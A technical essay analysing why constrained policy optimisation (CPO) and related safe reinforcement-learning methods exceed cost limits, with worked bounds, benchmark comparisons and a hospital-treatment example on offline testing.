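Here ε_C is the cost version of g_max. It is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. For the policy (0.55, 0.55), this average is 0.045 at the first step and 0.45 in s1, so ε_C is 0.45.

CPO's experiments used δ = 0.01. The table compares the bound at that value with the highest possible cost when each step costs at most 1.

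| γ | Largest violation under the bound | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.7 × ε_C | 10 |
| 0.99 | about 1,400 × ε_C | 100 |
| 0.995 | about 5,600 × ε_C | 200 |

Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and set the limit to 10 for two of their robots. To guarantee a violation of at most 1, a tenth of the limit, ε_C would have to be below 0.0002. The new policy's choice of action could then not change the expected later cost by more than 0.0002 in any state, but CPO does not limit ε_C.

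Halving δ lowers √(2δ) by only 29%, but the bound usually falls by more, because ε_C usually falls too when the new actions are closer to the old ones. If both √(2δ) and ε_C fall in proportion to √δ, the bound halves.

The proof assumes exact cost advantages and an exact value for the current policy's cost. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) claims more than the proof supports when it describes CPO as never exceeding the limit by more than a second-order error term, "keeping training safe". That description applies at best to the idealised update, and even then a bound of 1,400 × ε_C can allow a cost far above the limit.

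### Four causes of violation

A policy trained with CPO can exceed its limit for several reasons, and the bound covers only some of them. The examples below again use the two-step problem with a limit of 0.1.

The new policy visits costly states more often than the surrogate assumes. This mismatch is the surrogate error, which the bound covers, and it alone produces the cost of 0.3025 at p = 0.55.

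Suppose a sigmoid parameter controls each probability, and the cost is linearised in these parameters. The slope of p at 0.1 is 0.09, so the linearised cost reaches the limit of 0.1 when both parameters have risen by 5. The actual probabilities are then 0.94, the surrogate cost is 0.18 and the true cost is 0.89. A line search that checks the surrogate cost would shorten the step until p was at most 0.55. The bound doesn't cover the original step, which breaks the surrogate limit. But the proof uses only the conditions L_C(π) ≤ d and average KL ≤ δ, so with exact estimates the bound covers any step that meets both after the line search. If the line search accepts 1.5 times the target divergence, as in OmniSafe, the bound's coefficient rises by 22%.

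The surrogate is also subject to estimation error, because the number of harmful episodes varies from log to log. A log of 1,000 episodes contains ten on average. The surrogate gives each a weight of 20p − 1, so with exactly ten it permits p = 0.55, as before. With seven, which would not be unusual, it permits p = 0.76 and the true cost is 0.58. With 13, it permits p = 0.43 and the true cost is 0.19. Having three too few harmful episodes therefore raises the true cost by 0.28, while having three too many lowers it by only 0.11. The bound does not cover estimation error, and a line search on the same log would have the same error.

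Suppose the starting policy, which generated the data, takes each risk half the time, at a cost of 0.25, which is already over the limit. If the KL divergence at each decision may not exceed 0.01, one update can reduce p only to about 0.43, where the cost is still 0.185. The surrogate predicts 0.179, so surrogate error explains very little of the violation. The bound does not apply here because no policy in the trust region meets even the surrogate limit. It requires only that some policy in the region meet that limit, not that the starting policy do so.

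| Cause | Would a larger sample help? | Can the line search detect it? | Does the bound cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed states | No | No | Yes |
| Linearisation in parameters | No | Yes | Only after the line search |
| Estimation error | Yes | No | No |
| Starting policy over the limit | No | The estimate of c already shows it | Only if the surrogate limit is still reachable |

Papers on safe reinforcement learning often attribute CPO's violations to "approximation errors", which could refer to several of these causes. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) cites errors in estimating gradients and the matrix H. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) cites low-order Taylor expansions, which suggests linearisation in parameters. These explanations imply different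 solutions, since a larger batch would reduce noise in the gradient but not the error from linearising a curved function.

### CPO's own experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running round a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a narrower safe area. In Gather, it earns reward for collecting apples and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. A point-like robot and a four-legged "ant" did both tasks, and a humanoid did only Circle. The results are averages over five random seeds for the point-like robot and ten for the others.

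CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five combinations, and almost exactly at the limit in both tasks with the point-like robot. TRPO, trained without the limit, exceeded it, so the limits conflicted with the reward. Achiam and colleagues also tested a *primal-dual* method, which multiplies the cost by a penalty and subtracts the result from the reward. The penalty rises while the measured cost is over the limit. This method usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout it.

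These curves are evidence of CPO's performance over a whole training run, including its ability to recover from bad updates, but they give less information about any one surrogate. A policy that stays very close to its limit may still exceed it slightly much of the time, and an average over seeds can hide larger violations in individual runs.

In four of the five combinations, the curves also show a stricter cost than the true one. Achiam and colleagues added the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state to the true cost, which leaves some room under the real limit. When they measured the true cost with and without this addition, they found that it made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error, but that CPO nearly met the limit even without it. The error in these tasks was therefore much smaller than a bound of 5,600 × ε_C for most values of ε_C.

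Estimation error caused some of the trouble. CPO estimated advantages by combining observed costs with the predictions of a learned value function. For the ant and the humanoid, relying on observed costs alone led it to overestimate the cost gradient substantially and take unsafe steps. This may be because, when a policy is already over its limit, overestimating how quickly the cost will fall makes too short a step look sufficient, although an overestimate might otherwise be expected to make CPO more cautious. Achiam and colleagues avoided the problem by giving later observed costs less weight. They chose the weighting by trying three values in the simulator.

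Harm was sometimes rare, even in large batches. For the ant in Gather, each batch had 100,000 steps, or about 200 episodes of 500 steps, and the limit was 0.2 bombs per episode. If we ignore discounting, a policy at this limit collects about 40 bombs per batch. If the bombs are independent events, that count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 6, or 16% of the limit.

### The Safety Gym comparison

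*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for robots that must avoid hazards. It compared CPO with "Lagrangian" versions of TRPO and PPO, which use the same kind of adjustable penalty as the primal-dual method. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Safety Gym*, reported that the Lagrangian methods were "surprisingly better than CPO" and that this overturned an earlier result, which came from the work on CPO that Achiam had led.

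The reversal may be partly due to how the methods set their multipliers. CPO computes them from scratch at each update, using the current estimates. If those estimates underpredict the cost by a similar amount every time, CPO can settle above the limit by about that amount. A Lagrangian penalty keeps rising while the measured cost is over the limit, so a steady error in predicting the effect of an update matters less. This would help only while new measurements keep arriving.

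Lagrangian methods can also break the limit for long periods. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) notes that convergence proofs require the penalty to change more slowly than the policy, which may allow many violations before the penalty takes full effect. According to *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (2021), the Safety Gym results showed that constrained algorithms sometimes broke their limits, especially early in training. An untrained policy may well start over its limit, which could explain early violations without surrogate error.

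*Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) also found high rewards alongside violations in a later comparison. CPO earned the highest reward of the methods on two tasks but exceeded its limit on "all four tasks", although the paper lists five. We would expect this if an optimiser moved to the edge of a permitted set that was too large, but anything else that let the policy take more risk could have the same effect. One of the two tasks was Circle with a point-like robot, where CPO had followed its limit closely in Achiam and colleagues' experiments. CPO's safety therefore seems to depend heavily on its settings and implementation.

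### Newer measurements

Wagner and colleagues tested CPO on harder tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. They set the cost limit to zero, trained each policy for 20 million steps and averaged the results over five seeds. They also repeated four of the tasks with a limit of 15. In three, a robot with a simple body ("Point") or wheels ("Car") has to move round a circle, push a box or reach a goal. In the fourth, a swimming robot has to obey a speed limit.

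| Task | Average cost, limit 0 | Episodes without cost, limit 0 | Episodes without cost, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 0.98 | 99% | 54% |
| Point Push | 5.8 | 77% | 61% |
| Point Goal | 9.3 | 86% | 69% |
| Swimmer Velocity | 0.016 | 99% | 0.1% |

With a limit of zero, CPO still incurred costs in all four tasks. The change in which states the policy visited is probably not the main reason. CPO's updates were mostly at right angles to the reward gradient or pointed away from it, which Wagner and colleagues take as a sign that it often took recovery steps. The average reward was also negative in Push, Goal and Swimmer Velocity. The costs apparently arose because recovery steps failed to remove an existing violation completely, not because steps to increase reward overshot the limit.

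Wagner and colleagues suggest that rare costs and noisy gradients partly explain the violations that remain across all the methods they tested. The Point Goal results are consistent with this. Only 14% of episodes had any cost, so those episodes must have averaged about 66 to produce the overall average of 9.3. When a few episodes account for all the cost, estimates from a single batch can vary widely. The batches were also smaller than in the original CPO experiments, with 20,000 steps instead of 50,000 or 100,000.

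The optimiser readily incurred cost when the limit was raised to 15. In Swimmer Velocity, almost every episode then had some cost, although the reward hardly improved. This does not prove that CPO broke the higher limit, because Wagner and colleagues report only rewards and the share of episodes without cost for this test, not the average cost.

Wagner and colleagues also checked the approximations in their own method, SB-TRPO, which linearises the surrogates in the same way as CPO but chooses a different step. For each update, they compared the change that the linear formula predicted with the actual change in the surrogate on the same samples. They found that

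- the formula predicted the change in surrogate cost accurately,
- it underestimated the gain in surrogate reward,
- the quadratic approximation overestimated the KL divergence, so the trust region was stricter than intended.

These results suggest that linearisation in parameters caused little of the violation in SB-TRPO. They do not test the surrogate itself, because the "actual" change is also computed from the surrogate. Suppose the parameters in the two-step example were the probabilities p1 and p2. The linear formula would then match the surrogate exactly, and the same test would show no error for the move to p = 0.55, even though the true cost there is three times the prediction.

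Wagner and colleagues rely on theory to claim that the KL constraint guarantees that the surrogates stay close to the true values, citing a bound with the coefficient 4γ/(1 − γ)². With their settings of γ = 0.99 and a divergence of 0.01, the bound allows an error of 396 times the largest advantage. If each step costs at most 1, the total cost cannot exceed 100, so the guarantee is informative only when the largest advantage is below about 0.25. The bound also requires a limit on the divergence in every state, while the algorithm limits only an average.

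A direct test of the surrogate would compare its predicted cost for a new policy with the cost measured when that policy runs. CPO and SB-TRPO already collect the necessary data, but neither paper reports this comparison. The comparison would require many episodes. At the fourth small step in the two-step example, the surrogate predicts a cost of 0.097 and the true cost is 0.101. Measuring the true cost with a standard error of 0.002, half the difference, would take about 22,500 episodes. Combining the differences from many updates would make a consistent underestimate easier to detect.

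## Methods for keeping within the limit

An optimiser tends to choose a policy whose cost, as estimated by the surrogate, is right at the limit. One remedy is to tighten the limit during optimisation to allow for the surrogate's error. Other methods estimate the new policy's cost without assuming that it visits the logged states, or test the finished policy on data that was not used to optimise it.

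### Adding the error bound to the predicted cost

The stricter update that Achiam and colleagues derived before settling on CPO requires

L_C(π) + (bound on the surrogate error) ≤ d.

If the advantages are exact, the method is also guaranteed to meet the limit on a fixed log, because the bound depends on the distance from μ and not on where the next batch of data comes from.

In the two-step example, the earlier bound for a fixed number of steps is 4 × A_max × D_max². The largest cost advantage is 0.9, so a policy that takes both risks with probability p must satisfy

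0.2p − 0.01 + 3.6 (p − 0.1)² ≤ 0.1.

The largest such p is 0.233, where the true cost is 0.054. Without the bound, the surrogate permitted p = 0.55, where the true cost is 0.3025. The penalty is 3.6 times the actual error, so the optimiser stops well below 0.316, the highest p whose true cost meets the limit. New data from the policy at 0.233 would allow a second update to about 0.301, but an offline method cannot collect that data and has to stop at 0.233.

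The policy can change much less in longer processes. For γ = 0.99 the penalty is 39,600 × A_max × D_max². If A_max is 1 and the predicted cost is 1 below the limit, the new policy can shift only half a percentage point of probability in each state.

A smaller, hand-picked margin allows longer steps but removes the guarantee. In the example, lowering the optimiser's limit from 0.1 to 0.05 gives p = 0.3 and a true cost of 0.09, which is within the original limit. Lowering it only to 0.06 gives p = 0.35 and a true cost of 0.1225, which exceeds 0.1. Choosing between these margins requires an estimate of the surrogate error, which the surrogate does not provide.

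Three newer methods change the constraint in other ways. Their developers tested them only in simulators, collecting fresh data after each update, so the results do not show how well they would work on a fixed log.

### A trust region with a barrier

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, build the cost limit into the trust region itself. Their method, Constrained TRPO (C-TRPO), adds a *barrier* to the KL divergence. Let m be the old policy's margin, d − J_C, and let m′ be the new policy's margin. In the ideal version, with the function used in the experiments, the new policy must satisfy

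average D_KL + β × [ m ln(m/m′) − m + m′ ] ≤ δ.

The term in brackets grows without limit as m′ approaches zero, so a trust region of any size contains only safe policies. The number β sets the strength of the barrier.

Computing m′ requires the true cost of a policy that has not run. C-TRPO therefore replaces m′ with the surrogate's predicted margin and swaps m and m′ in the barrier. In the two-step example, m is 0.09. At p = 0.4 the true cost is 0.16, so the ideal trust region excludes this policy. But the surrogate predicts a cost of 0.07 and a margin of 0.03, so the practical barrier is only 0.027. Even at p = 0.55, where the predicted cost reaches the limit, the barrier is 0.09 instead of infinite. A large enough δ would therefore permit the same unsafe policy as before.

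The barrier in C-TRPO slows the approach to the limit. C-TRPO computes its step as TRPO does, but its quadratic approximation also penalises changes in cost, more heavily when the margin m below the limit is small. With δ = 0.01 and β = 1, the barrier alone keeps the change in linearised cost in one step to at most √(0.02m), which is 0.32 for a margin of 5 and 0.03 for a margin of 0.05. If the policy still exceeds the limit, C-TRPO minimises cost until the measured cost falls to 80% of the limit before it returns to increasing reward.

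Milosevic and colleagues prove a worst-case bound with the same form as CPO's. Any part of δ that the barrier uses is unavailable for changing the policy, so the bound is never larger than CPO's for the same δ. If the barrier uses half of δ, the bound falls by 29%, from about 1,400 to 990 times ε_C when γ = 0.99. They also prove that the policy never leaves the safe set if the gradients are exact and the steps are infinitely small.

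C-TRPO and nine other methods were trained for 10 million steps on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds each. "Total violation" in the table is the amount by which the expected cost exceeded the limit, summed over training.

| Task | Total violation, CPO | Total violation, C-TRPO | Final cost, CPO | Final cost, C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Velocity | 1,324 | 244 | 25.1 | 18.8 |
| Half-Cheetah Velocity | 1,142 | 105 | 23.1 | 20.0 |
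| Hopper Velocity | 3,568 | 1,056 | 25.7 | 20.4 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 117 | 186 | 16.2 | 12.2 |
| Racecar Circle | 2,247 | 1,466 | 23.1 | 21.7 |
| Point Goal | 2,532 | 2,460 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
| Point Push | 2,701 | 2,626 | 28.9 | 27.1 |
| Car Button | 6,067 | 6,300 | 33.5 | 36.8 |

C-TRPO greatly reduced violations on several tasks, with rewards similar to CPO's, but made little difference on the last three. This difference is lost when results are averaged over tasks, and Milosevic and colleagues class C-TRPO as probably safe in their overall summary. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) found a similar pattern in a later rerun, reported in *CSPO*, with a limit of 25. C-TRPO met the limit on all five speed-limit tasks but exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks, ending at 28.3, 28.9 and 34.8.

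The barrier itself accounts for part of the improvement. C-TRPO without the 80% recovery rule still had less total violation than CPO with the rule. Estimation error remains a problem, since violations on Ant Velocity increased as Milosevic and colleagues added noise to the cost estimates.

### Limiting the chance of a costly episode

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the probability that an episode's total cost C exceeds a threshold ℓ, instead of limiting the average cost. Their method, Canary, uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds this probability using only the mean and standard deviation σ of C. To keep the probability at or below ε, it is enough that the mean is at most ℓ and

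(1/ε − 1) σ² ≤ (ℓ − mean)².

For ε = 0.02, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below ℓ. If C were normally distributed, about two would be enough. The inequality is so strict because it must hold for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation.

Canary estimates σ from the averages of the total cost C and its square, C². Each step's contribution to C² depends on the cost accumulated before it, so Canary adds that accumulated cost to the state. The algorithm can then assign each step its contribution and build linear surrogates for both averages. Both surrogates still assume that the new policy visits the same states as the old one.

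Cantelli's inequality is often conservative enough to cover this error, but not always. In the two-step example, C is either 0 or 1, so with ℓ = 1 Cantelli's bound equals the true probability of harm and adds no margin. The surrogates for C and C² are also identical. If the limit on the probability of harm is 0.1, Canary's constraint reduces to L_C ≤ 0.1 and permits p = 0.55, as CPO's constraint does.

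Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's worst-case bound to their constraint, but the bound assumes exact advantages and contains the term 1/(1 − γ_C)², where γ_C is the discount factor for costs. Their experiments use γ_C = 1, which makes the bound infinite.

The experiments compared Canary with CPO, which here limited the measured share of costly episodes directly, and with CVaR-CPO, which limits the average cost of the worst episodes. The agents were a robot ant with a limited energy budget, a point-like robot avoiding hazards, and an agent crossing a small icy grid. The target was a 2% chance of exceeding the cost threshold. The figures come from the second half of training, over 30 seeds.

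| Environment | Method | Chance of exceeding the threshold | Seeds within 2% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| Point Goal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| Icy grid | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

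Canary was the safest method but earned much less reward than CPO. In the first two environments, the final policy from every seed violated the Cantelli constraint. Most of these policies still met the 2% target, because the inequality overstated their risk. The extra safety therefore came from a loose inequality and not from a more accurate prediction of the new policy's cost.

### Recovering faster from a violation

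Belouadah and colleagues address a different weakness, the slow response of Lagrangian penalties, which can also remain high after the policy has recovered.

Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO) adds an immediate correction whenever the predicted cost exceeds the limit. If the violation is v and the cost gradient has length G, then under the linear approximation, the shortest parameter step that removes the violation has length v/G. For a violation of 0.1, this length is 0.2 when G is 0.5 and 0.05 when G is 2. CSPO therefore increases the penalty weight by αv/G², where α is the fraction of the violation that the correction aims to remove.

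The correction is zero while the predicted cost is within the limit, so it does not prevent violations that the surrogate fails to predict. In the two-step example, CSPO would also permit p = 0.55. Belouadah and colleagues prove that the correction does not change the solutions of their constrained problem. As written, that problem averages advantages over the new policy's states, which would make the predicted cost exact. The algorithm, however, averages over trajectories from the old policy.

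A quick correction is useful when fresh data is available. CSPO's average cost was below the limit of 25 on all nine tasks, while PPO with an ordinary Lagrangian penalty exceeded it on four. On Point Goal, CSPO achieved a reward of 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, compared with 21.8 at a cost of 22.0 for the ordinary penalty. It did worse on Half-Cheetah, where its reward was 2,008 and another method, FOCOPS, achieved 2,871 within the same limit. Belouadah and colleagues set α to 0.85 for the speed-limit tasks and 0.3 for navigation. They also propose a version that sets α from the size of the current violation, so users would not have to choose it for each type of task.

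### Using the new policy's own state distribution

Expected cost, like policy value, is exactly linear in the state–action frequencies x(s, a), because each visit to a given state–action pair has a fixed cost. A method that works with the new policy's frequencies can therefore impose the cost limit without approximation, provided the frequencies meet the earlier conditions on visits.

The log contains frequencies under μ. Methods in the DICE ("distribution correction estimation") family therefore estimate w(s, a), the ratio of the new policy's frequency to the logged one, and use it to reweight the logged costs. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the optimisation problem behind one such method, OptiDICE, which chooses the ratios to maximise reward, with a penalty for moving far from the logged frequencies. OptiDICE then has to find a policy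 that produces the chosen frequencies.

Suppose a log of the two-step example contains 1,000 episodes. About 100 take the first risk and reach s1, and ten of these also take the second risk. For the policy p = 0.55, the conditions on visits imply that 55% of episodes reach s1 and 30.25% take both risks. All ten logged cases of the second risk caused harm, so the estimated cost is 0.3025, which is correct. The surrogate would give 0.1 from the same log.

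The remaining difficulty is coverage. If the second risky action harmed only one patient in five, the true cost would be 0.0605, and the estimate would depend on how many of the ten logged cases caused harm. In 11% of logs, none of the ten would cause harm, and the estimated cost would be zero. If the log contained no second risky action at all, w would be infinite for any policy that took it. The method would then have to exclude the action or guess its effect from other states.

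### Learning a new Q-function for each policy

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, avoid relying on the logged state distribution without having to estimate state frequencies. In each round, their algorithm learns a policy that minimises the main objective plus a penalty for constraint costs. It then estimates J_C(π) by *fitted Q evaluation*, which uses the log to re-estimate the Q-function for the new policy and averages the result over starting states. Finally, it raises the penalty for each constraint the policy breaks.

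The output is a mixture that picks one of the learned policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it throughout. The mixture can therefore stay within the limit on average even if some of its policies exceed it. In a hospital, some patients would then be treated under a policy that exceeds the limit.

Le and colleagues prove that the mixture approximately satisfies each constraint with high probability, given enough data, enough iterations and a high enough cap on the penalties. The proof assumes that the chosen class of Q-functions can represent every update exactly. It also assumes a limit on how much more often any sequence of policies could reach a given state and action than that pair appears in the log. In the two-step example, a policy that always takes both risks causes harm 100 times as often as the behaviour policy. If harm required 20 risks in a row, the factor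 would be 10^20.

In a test on an 8 × 8 frozen lake, the agent had to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The log contained 5,000 trajectories, and the limit on the chance of falling was 0.1, about 75% of the behaviour policy's chance. Ignoring discounting, the log therefore contained about 670 falls, so falls were not rare. The learned policies always met the limit in testing and reached the goal nearly as often as an unconstrained online method. In a car-racing task with limits on braking and distance from the centre of the lane, the first few policies braked too much, but the final mixture of policies met both limits.

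### Projecting onto the safe frequencies

Constrained Offline Policy Optimization (COPO), which Polosky, da Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Offline Policy Optimization*, introduced, has two stages. It first finds a policy with high reward, ignoring the cost limit, and estimates its state–action frequencies. It then looks for the closest frequencies that meet the limit:

minimise the distance from x to x_reward, subject to an average cost per step of at most d.

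Suppose the highest-reward policy in the two-step example takes both risks every time. If closeness is measured by total variation between the frequencies, the nearest policy with an expected cost of 0.1 takes the first risk every time and the second 10% of the time. Taking the first risk less often as well would change more of the frequencies. The second stage uses only closeness and cost to choose a policy, so it may miss a safe policy with a higher reward.

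Polosky and colleagues also derive an upper confidence bound for the cost. The bound is the highest cost estimate under any reweighting of the logged samples within a chosen distance ξ/n of equal weights, where n is the number of samples. Setting ξ to 3.84 gives a 95% bound in the limit of unlimited data. Their finite-sample guarantee requires a much larger ξ. Its failure probability includes the factor 6 exp(−ξ/18), so ξ would have to be at least 86 for 95% confidence, even without the terms for the complexity of the learned functions. The guarantee also assumes that the frequency ratios are bounded, which is again a condition on coverage. The printed algorithm uses the ordinary projection without this confidence bound, so the experiments provide little evidence about the bound.

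On a 5 × 5 grid, Polosky and colleagues ran COPO and Le and colleagues' method 100 times at each of five cost limits. Both methods always met the limit. COPO's average reward was higher, 0.897 compared with 0.821, and its costs varied less at four of the five limits. The log covered the grid unusually well, with 250,000 steps from a random policy. On a simulated two-legged walker, Le and colleagues' method, adapted for continuous actions, ended with a cost 10.4% higher than COPO's.

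*COptiDICE* (2022) extends OptiDICE to cost limits and allows for uncertainty by weighting each logged transition exponentially more the more it contributes to the estimated cost. The optimiser therefore has to meet the limit on a pessimistic version of the data, which reduces the risk of exceeding it when the log has slightly too few costly events. However, both methods only reweight logged costs, so if the log happens to contain none, the estimated cost is zero under any weighting.

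### Comparing methods on DSRL

Recent work mostly compares offline methods on DSRL, a public collection of logs from simulated robots and cars. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses all 38 tasks and includes COptiDICE among its baselines. Researchers train each policy on a log, then run it in the simulator, so the benchmark measures true costs and can reveal surrogate error that a check on the log would miss.

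A policy that counts as safe on DSRL is not necessarily safe in every episode or state. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) divides a policy's average episode cost by the limit and counts the policy as safe if the result is at most 1. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision* also averages over three cost limits, so a method with normalised costs of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.6 would average 0.97 and count as safe, although it exceeded one limit by 60%.

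Different papers may score cost on different scales. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the cost by the limit. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) subtracts a minimum cost, then divides by the difference between the maximum and minimum. If costs range from 0 to 100 and the limit is 20, a policy with a cost of 30 scores 1.5 on the first scale and 0.3 on the second.

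*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) tests a more cautious method on 15 DSRL tasks. The method selects trajectories for training and certifies the selection where it can. Otherwise, it returns a conservative selection and an explicit refusal to certify it. A hospital would need this kind of refusal because it has no simulator to reveal that a policy is unsafe.

### Testing a policy on held-out data

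A *held-out test* sets aside part of the log before training begins. The optimiser chooses a policy using the rest, and the test then uses the reserved part to compute an upper confidence bound on the policy's true cost. The policy passes if the bound is at most d; otherwise, the hospital keeps its current policy. The test controls estimation error whether the optimiser chose the policy using a surrogate, a frequency method or guesswork.

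The test must estimate the true cost, for example by full importance sampling, rather than the surrogate cost. With 100,000 held-out episodes from the two-step example, a 95% upper bound on the surrogate cost of the policy with p = 0.5 would be about 0.095, so the policy would pass even though its true cost is 0.25.

Test data must be kept separate from the data used for optimisation, because the optimiser tends to choose policies whose harm is understated in the data it uses. In the earlier example with 20 states like s1, testing on the same log would show no harm in the two or so states that the optimiser picks. If the true harm rate is one in five, taking the risky action another ten times in each of two such states would reveal at least one harmful outcome 99% of the time.

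Repeated testing causes the same problem. A 95% test has up to a 5% chance of passing a policy that is just over the limit. If a hospital tried 20 such policies, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. The hospital would have to use a stricter test for each policy or collect new test data.

### What 1,000 episodes can establish

Suppose 1,000 held-out episodes come from the behaviour policy in the two-step example, which takes each risk with probability 0.1. To test a new policy with p = 0.55, we can use importance sampling, which gives each harmful episode a weight of (0.55/0.1)² = 30.25. The new policy's true rate of harm is therefore 30.25 times the behaviour policy's rate, q, so an upper bound on q gives an upper bound on the new policy's rate.

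An exact 95% upper bound on q is the highest q that gives at least a 5% chance of seeing as few harmful episodes as the log contains. With none in 1,000 episodes, the bound on q is 0.0030 and the bound on the cost is 0.0905, so the policy passes. With even one, the bound on the cost is about 0.14 and the policy fails. Since the true q is 0.01, only about one log in 23,000 would have no harmful episodes.

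The test therefore almost always rejects the policy with p = 0.55. In about 78% of logs, there is also enough evidence to conclude that this policy is unsafe, because the lower end of a 90% confidence interval for its cost is above the limit of 0.1. For a log with ten harmful episodes, which is the average, the interval runs from 0.16 to 0.51.

Showing that a safe policy is safe is harder:

| p | True cost | Weight of a harmful episode | Most harmful episodes allowed | Chance of passing |
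|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 4 | 16 | 97% |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 6.25 | 9 | 46% |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 9 | 5 | 7% |
| 0.55 | 0.3025 | 30.25 | 0 | 0.004% |

The policy p = 0.3 meets the limit but passes the test only 7% of the time, because ten harmful episodes are too few to distinguish a cost of 0.09 from one slightly above 0.1. If the hospital has only 1,000 episodes and reserves half for testing, the chance of passing at p = 0.2 falls from 97% to 76%.

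The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of harmful episodes. Tangri and Calliess show that when the probability q of a rare event is estimated directly from N episodes, the variance of the estimate divided by q² is proportional to 1/(qN). Here qN is 10, so the standard deviation is about 32% of the estimate. Reducing it to 10% would take about 10,000 episodes, or 100,000 if harm were ten times rarer. Estimating the mean and variance of the cost can be easier when many episodes have some cost and only a few have a lot, but it does not help here because only the harmful episodes have any cost.

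This test also benefits from all harmful episodes in the example having the same weight. A more general bound, Hoeffding's inequality, requires only that the weighted costs lie in a known range, here 0 to 30.25. With 1,000 episodes it adds 1.17 to the estimate, so the resulting bound is useless for a cost that cannot exceed 1. Even if no episode were harmful, lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 137,000 episodes.

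Even when a policy passes the test, the result depends on the behaviour policy's probabilities. If the hospital estimated these as 0.12 when they were actually 0.1, the estimated cost at p = 0.55 would be about 30% too low, and the confidence bound does not account for this error. It also does not cover treatments that clinicians never gave or patients who differ from those in the log.
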